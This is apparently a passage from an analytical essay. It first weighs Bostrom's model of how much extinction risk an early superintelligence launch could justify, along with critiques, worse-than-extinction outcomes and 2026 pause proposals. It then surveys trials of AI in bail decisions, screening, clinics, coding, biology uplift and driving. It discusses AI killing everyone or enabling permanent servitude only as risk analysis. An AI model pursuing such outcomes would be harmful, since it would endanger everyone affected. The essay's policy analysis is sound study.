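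Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but Haggstrom thinks a solid majority should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Jan Kulveit, another critic, made a similar point about the comparison with surgery, which seems to leave the decision to a planner rather than the patient. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final choice and still want someone to analyse the trade-offs. This answer justifies doing the analysis, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result.

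The forum user habryka objected more strongly to counting only existing people, arguing that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics and that its implications are worth working out. But habryka pointed out that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating that they depend on this view. For example, it calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence, although surgery endangers only the patient.

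Another reply drew on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The basic model then gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom answered that the basic model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that killing people deliberately may be wrong for other reasons. The answer is fair, but it means nobody should treat the 97% figure as a limit for policy.

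The limit also depends on the assumption that everyone benefits. If a successful launch gave 1,400 years to only a tenth of people and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall from 97% to 77%. Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. If the treatments go mainly to the rich, the argument that an early launch helps the worst off is much weaker.

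### Outcomes worse than extinction

So far a failure has been worth 0, on the assumption that everyone dies. The forum user cousin_it objected that a failed attempt at alignment could be much worse. For example, powerful people who align an AI with their own wishes may be able to keep everyone else in servitude forever. Others in the discussion doubted that the powerful would want this, since they wouldn't need human labour. But cousin_it replied that people also seek power over others because they enjoy it.

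If such outcomes make the average value of a failure negative, the acceptable risk falls. With success worth 100 and the world without superintelligence worth 40:

| Average value of a failure (B) | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% |
| −100 | 30% |
| −500 | 10% |

The worst outcomes can make failure worse than extinction on average, even if they are unlikely. If nine failures in ten cause extinction, worth 0, and the tenth leads to a future worth −1,000, the average failure is worth −100.

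Medicine that keeps people alive for 1,400 years could also prolong suffering for that long. Suppose a tenth of failures leave everyone alive for 1,400 years, and each of those years is ten times as bad as a good year is good. An average failure is then worth −1,400 good years, and the highest acceptable chance of failure in Bostrom's basic model falls from 97% to 1,360/2,800, or about 49%.

These outcomes also make waiting more attractive. In the earlier example, waiting ten years beat running the system now by 15.5. If an average failure is worth −100 instead of 0, running it now is worth 70 − 30 = 40, the same as never running it. Waiting is worth 85.5 − 10 = 75.5, so its advantage over running the system now more than doubles, to 35.5.

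A world that never runs a superintelligence could also be worse than extinction. A permanent dictatorship would lower N, and Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong system of control and push the world toward totalitarianism.

### What the 2026 proposals buy with delay

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks could keep up, while acknowledging that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic is starting with 14 days for its own models.

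Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives an upper estimate of how many people now alive would die because of a delay. If a 90-day wait delayed superintelligence by 90 days, and superintelligence would have prevented every death in that time, the wait would lead to about 15 million deaths, or 0.19% of the world's population. It would therefore prevent more deaths than it causes if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.19 percentage points. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a 90-day wait reduces it by about 0.5 points and is clearly worthwhile. If the risk falls by only a hundredth each year, the wait reduces it by 0.05 points and causes more deaths than it prevents.

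This estimate covers a single wait. The rule would apply to each new model, so the harms and benefits of waiting could both add up. But Amodei's proposal restricts only the use of a model to build its successor. The model could work on cancer in the meantime, so the wait would delay fewer cures than estimated.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's proposal but thinks it doesn't go nearly far enough. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, forecasts AI development and wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland agrees that development should resume if China is determined to race whatever happens, but as slowly as the competition allows.

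Lifland and Amodei also seem to disagree about how quickly safety work can succeed. As Lifland reads the essay, Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, even with AI helping the safety researchers. If Lifland is right, Bostrom's short pause before launch wouldn't achieve much, since it relies on rapid progress once the system exists. But slow progress justifies a long wait only if one cares enough about future people. In Bostrom's basic model, it is better to launch immediately if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year.

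Others worry that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress currently depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. To wolajacy, never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks people are unlikely to stop for an extremely long time, because they won't forget a technology that could do so much for them. Grace also thinks that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little.

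In the example with a ten-year wait, pausing is worth 85.5(1 − r) + 40r, where r is the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Pausing is better than running the system now, which is worth 70, as long as r is below 34%. The limit falls to about 21% for someone who thinks the world without superintelligence is worth only 10 instead of 40. If they think it is worth 80, even a pause that is certain to become permanent is better than running the system now.

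## Trials that compare results with and without the AI

Most of the values in the previous section were guesses, because nobody can give a superintelligence to half the world and compare it with the other half. Researchers have made smaller comparisons with less powerful AI, studying judges, radiologists, clinics, programmers and students with and without it. The results are less consistent than the systems' benchmark scores would suggest.

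### Estimating what nobody can observe

A doctor treats each patient either with an AI's help or without it, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. A randomised trial can't recover it for any particular patient, but it can estimate the average. Researchers use a lottery to decide which patients' doctors get the AI, and the patients whose doctors go without it form the *control arm*. Since only chance separates the two groups, they should contain about the same mix of patients. The control arm's average result is then a fair estimate of how the other group would have done without the AI. If Z is 1 for cases with the AI and 0 for cases in the control arm, and Y is the result, the estimated net difference is

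$$\hat\Delta = \bar Y_{Z=1} - \bar Y_{Z=0},$$

where the bars stand for averages.

Without the lottery, this subtraction can give the wrong sign, as it would for the power company that switched on its AI controller only during storms.

Chance can still put more of the healthier patients in one group. If about half of all patients recover, a trial with 100 patients in each group is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and a trial with 10,000 in each by about 0.7. Researchers therefore report a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. A small trial of a useful AI often has an interval that includes zero, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the AI makes no difference. Even a very large trial measures only the average effect, not how many people the AI harmed.

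### The judge, the algorithm and the two together

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how one trial can compare the human alone, the human with the AI's advice, and the AI alone.

One trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether newly arrested people can go home after signing a promise to return to court or must deposit cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment, which is much simpler than a modern language model, scores each person's risk from their age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A lottery determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

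A judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have committed one. The second kind of mistake is hard to count because nobody knows what a person who had to post bail would have done if released unconditionally. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

Random assignment gets around it for the comparison between the judge with and without advice. Suppose the judge decides 100 cases without the recommendation and releases 75 people, of whom 15 commit a new crime and 60 don't. In another 100 cases, with the recommendation, the judge releases 70, of whom 11 commit a crime and 59 don't. Let K be the number of people in each hundred who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows K, but the lottery makes it about the same in both groups. The mistakes are then

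$$15 + (K - 60) = K - 45 \quad\text{without the advice, and}\quad 11 + (K-59) = K-48 \quad\text{with it.}$$

The advice prevents three mistakes per hundred cases, whatever K is.

The algorithm never decided a case alone in the trial, but researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in every case. When it agrees with the judge, both are equally right or wrong, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree. Among cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the algorithm was harsher than the judge in 20.7%. The judge released those people, so the researchers could see what they did afterward. In another 9.4%, the judge demanded cash from someone the algorithm would have recommended releasing. Nobody knows what those people would have done if released, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst possibilities and report a range.

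In interim data from about 1,900 hearings, the judge agreed with the algorithm somewhat more often after seeing its advice, but made mistakes at the same rate. The algorithm alone did significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who posed no problem. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

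The ranking is different in breast screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which radiologists and an AI read the same women's scans. One radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. An AI's value therefore depends on whether it advises a person or replaces one, and results from a trial of one arrangement don't necessarily apply to the other.

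As Ben-Michael and colleagues explain, the bail study also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in the next. If the judge learned from the scores to look for certain warning signs, and then looked for them in cases without scores, the control arm would no longer show how a judge decides without the AI.

### Better notes and healthier patients

A trial can only measure what its budget and duration allow, and the easiest thing to measure is often loosely related to what people care about. Researchers at Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, studied the same AI assistant, AI Consult, in two ways, which makes their work an unusually clear example.

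AI Consult runs in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record. It shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a mistake it detects, and the clinician has to read the red warnings but may ignore their advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who didn't, 39,849 in all. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the AI. But when the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

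A randomised trial then measured patients' health directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged to have occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

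The AI looks slightly worse in those raw figures but better in the adjusted ones. The trial assigned clinicians, not patients, by lottery, and at some clinics one group saw far more patients than the other. At one clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 of 1,489 patients, and at another only 90 of 675. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI led to 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They conclude that it didn't reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest.

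Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the patient records were considerably more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. Patients may have received better care, with benefits that take longer than two weeks to appear or that the trial was too small to detect. But AI Consult comments on what clinicians write down, so it could also have improved the records without helping patients as much, and the records alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

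A result that isn't statistically significant isn't enough reason for a clinic to switch the AI off. Running the model costs about $40 per 1,000 patients, and the trial found average antibiotic savings of about $150 per 1,000, though Agweyu and colleagues warn that the full cost of owning the system is higher. If a clinic's best estimate is five fewer failures at little or no cost, the expected net difference is positive, but far less certain than one might infer from the 16% drop in diagnostic errors. Settling the question would take a much larger trial, with more than 100,000 patients needed to detect a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays.

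In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or by radiologists using an AI. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or lower, and two read each scan that scored 10.

In early results, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do with the AI. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some of those that screening finds would never have caused any trouble. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*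 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it.

The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to test whether the AI was at most 20% worse than the two radiologists, and the result met that standard because 1.18 is below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that the AI reduces interval cancers. The case for using the AI is that it probably does at least as well with much less work. The value of the time saved depends on how the radiologists use it. Interval cancers are also a proxy for deaths, which screening is mainly meant to prevent but which take many more years to count.

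### Control arms that already use AI

A control group is supposed to show what happens without the AI, but keeping the AI's influence out of it is becoming harder. In the Penda trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult, and clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss their patients. If the AI's good advice reaches the control group, the two groups' results become more alike and the AI looks less useful than it is.

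METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran its first trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them time, according to Fortune, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

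METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people choosier.

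Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take five hours each with or without AI, and four take 20 hours each without it and two hours with it. All ten take 110 hours without AI and 38 with it, a saving of 65%. If the developer submits only the first six for fear of having to do the four long ones by hand, the trial will find no saving, even though it assigns tasks fairly at random, because it only covers tasks on which AI saves no time.

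The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. METR thinks its newer figures probably understate the time saved. It also thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

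Paying more might bring the reluctant developers back, but they would still be used to working with AI. One of them compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A developer who stops using AI after relying on it for a year is in a different position from one who never started. The trial therefore measures the effect of taking AI away now, as with the ambulance dispatchers who were out of practice. Finding out whether adopting AI was a good idea in the first place would require developers who never came to rely on it, and there are fewer and fewer of them.

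In some trials, the control group may use a different AI. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, ran a randomised trial with 2,379 students at a large American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students with access also took part much less in the course's online activities. The other students presumably still had ordinary chatbots, so the trial can't show how students would have done with no AI. But the university needed to know whether to add this tutor, and the trial does show that it would have done better not to.

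### Results about models that people have stopped using

Trials take time to recruit people, follow them and publish, and developers release new versions in the meantime. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its software and published its final results more than three years after the last women joined. By then there was a version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on past scans and found that the new version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the highest score to 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. A clinic that installs version 2.1 is probably getting something at least as good as the AI in the trial, but the evidence for that comes from this retrospective study, not from a randomized comparison.

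*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on practical tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, but the difference wasn't significant. This surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts, because models were already beating specialists on written biology tests. Regulators who want to know how much risk a model adds need this sort of trial, since a test score doesn't compare what people can do with and without the model.

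Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. In an account of the trial published by METR (2026), a co-author proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker tests in between. The co-author notes that this only makes sense if companies can tighten safeguards after a release, which they can't do once they have published a model's weights. By November 2026 the 2025 result was already a poor guide. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that newer models give more accurate advice than the ones in the trial.

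An outdated trial is still useful for its control arm. Experts used to disagree about how well beginners do without AI. The control arm provides a rough figure, which should change more slowly than the models do. Researchers can compare later results with it, but cautiously, because the later participants may differ.

### Driverless cars and the drivers they replace

The evidence on driverless cars is observational, because nobody randomly assigns journeys to driverless taxis or human drivers. Researchers compare the crash records of the two, and have to construct the human baseline themselves.

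By June 2026, driverless cars run by the American company Waymo had driven about 271 million miles in five areas. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The comparison counts every such crash, whoever was at fault, and uses data on human drivers from the same areas and period (Waymo, 2026).

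A baseline taken from human drivers can be wrong because they often don't report minor crashes. They also drive older cars and use different roads at different times. Researchers try to correct for these differences. The result also depends partly on the kind of crash. In an early study of 7.1 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 80% below the human benchmark for crashes with a reported injury and 55% below it for all crashes reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

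The choice of human drivers for comparison matters less than one might expect. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than a stricter baseline, drivers of the newest cars with modern driver-assistance systems.

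The figures come largely from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them, and an observational study can always miss a difference between the groups. But for serious crashes, the benchmark would have to be almost 20 times too high for the cars to be no safer than people. An error that large is much less plausible than one that would erase the 4% saving in METR's second trial, so a large effect in an observational study can be better evidence than a small one in a randomised trial.

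The crash rate doesn't account for how many miles people travel. If a cheap driverless taxi replaces a car journey, passengers and everyone around them are probably safer. If it replaces a train journey, it puts another car on the road and should be compared with the train. A per-mile comparison counts both journeys as the same improvement.

### What governments ask for

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) tells departments to consider a randomised trial first, because software makes it easy to control who uses an AI and when. It lists three things that a lottery could decide:

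| What the lottery decides | Control arm |
| --- | --- |
| Who gets the AI | People without it |
| When they get it | People who get it later |
| Who gets encouragement or training to use it | People who have the AI but get no encouragement |

Encouraging some staff to use the AI is useful when a department can't refuse anyone access, but estimating the AI's effect then takes an extra calculation. Suppose encouragement raises the share of staff who use the AI from 30% to 60%, and the share of cases staff finish on time rises by 3 percentage points. Only 30% of staff changed their behaviour, so the effect on them was about 3/0.3 = 10 percentage points, provided the encouragement didn't help in any other way.

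If departments can't assign the AI by lottery, they can compare how results change over time with and without it. Suppose yearly deaths fall from 100 to 90 at a hospital that installs an AI, and from 100 to 94 at similar hospitals that don't. The AI's estimated effect is then 4 fewer deaths a year, not 10. This estimate is valid only if deaths would have changed by the same amount at all the hospitals without the AI.

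The guidance also tells departments to record exactly what "business as usual" is before they introduce the AI. This is probably its most valuable advice, because they can't do it later. An office that writes down only "staff process applications by hand" won't know afterwards whether some staff were already pasting applications into a free chatbot. Because AI systems keep changing, the guidance recommends quick checks during the rollout and regular evaluations after it, with separate results for different groups of people.

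The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, but the tests don't need a control arm. AI is high-impact if agencies use it as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice, and write an assessment of the system's expected benefits and possible effects. It must then monitor the system and stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum requirements. An agency could do all this and show that its system works well without finding out whether its staff did better before.

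### From one trial to a whole society

A good trial of one AI tutor is weak evidence about how another will perform. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports on one study in which an AI assistant hurt college students' grades and another that found tentative evidence that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling middle schoolers. More trials with different tutors and students would gradually solve this problem. A deeper problem would remain, because an AI's effect on its users can depend on how many other people have it.

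Suppose 200 people apply for 100 equally good jobs, and an AI can improve their applications without making anyone better at the work.

| Applicants with the AI | Chance of a job with it | Chance of a job without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 50% |
| Half, chosen by lottery | 60% | 40% |
| All | 50% | – |

The trial in the middle row correctly finds that, among its participants, the AI raises the chance of getting a job by 20 points. But if everyone gets the AI, nobody's chances improve. If nobody had it, applicants in the control arm would have had a 50% chance. Their 40% is too low to use as the baseline because they lost jobs to applicants who had the AI.

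To put this generally, write Y(z, s) for the average result of someone whose own access to the AI is z, when a share s of the population has access. A trial in a population where that share is s estimates

$$Y(1,s) - Y(0,s),$$

while a society deciding whether to have the technology at all needs

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0).$$

A trial's result matches the effect of running the AI if other people's access doesn't affect the outcome. This is roughly true of reading breast scans but plainly false for job applications, where a trial can overstate the benefit. A trial can also understate it. If an AI finds security flaws in software that everyone uses, and the software's developers fix them, people in the control arm benefit as much as anyone else, so the trial finds no difference even though the AI has helped them all.

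Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole towns instead of individuals. If every job applicant in some towns gets the AI and nobody in the others does, the trial includes the effects of competition between applicants in the same town. But people apply for jobs in other towns, and price changes, scientific discoveries and political arguments spread much further. Assigning whole countries would capture more of these effects, but there are too few countries for random assignment to produce comparable groups, and none would agree to it.

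Trials can also miss long-term effects. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on AI for long enough may lose some of their own skills. A three-month trial can't detect this, or what happens to clinicians who trained with AI from the start. Trials also leave out some of the people who will use the technology, such as those who want a chatbot to help them commit fraud, because they don't volunteer for research.

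Comparing countries that adopt AI quickly with countries that don't is the closest anyone can get to a trial of the technology as a whole. But quick adopters tend to be richer and differ in many other ways, which could explain differences in their results. AI also affects the slower adopters, because they buy the quick adopters' products, read what their models write and compete with their firms, so their results don't show what would happen without AI.
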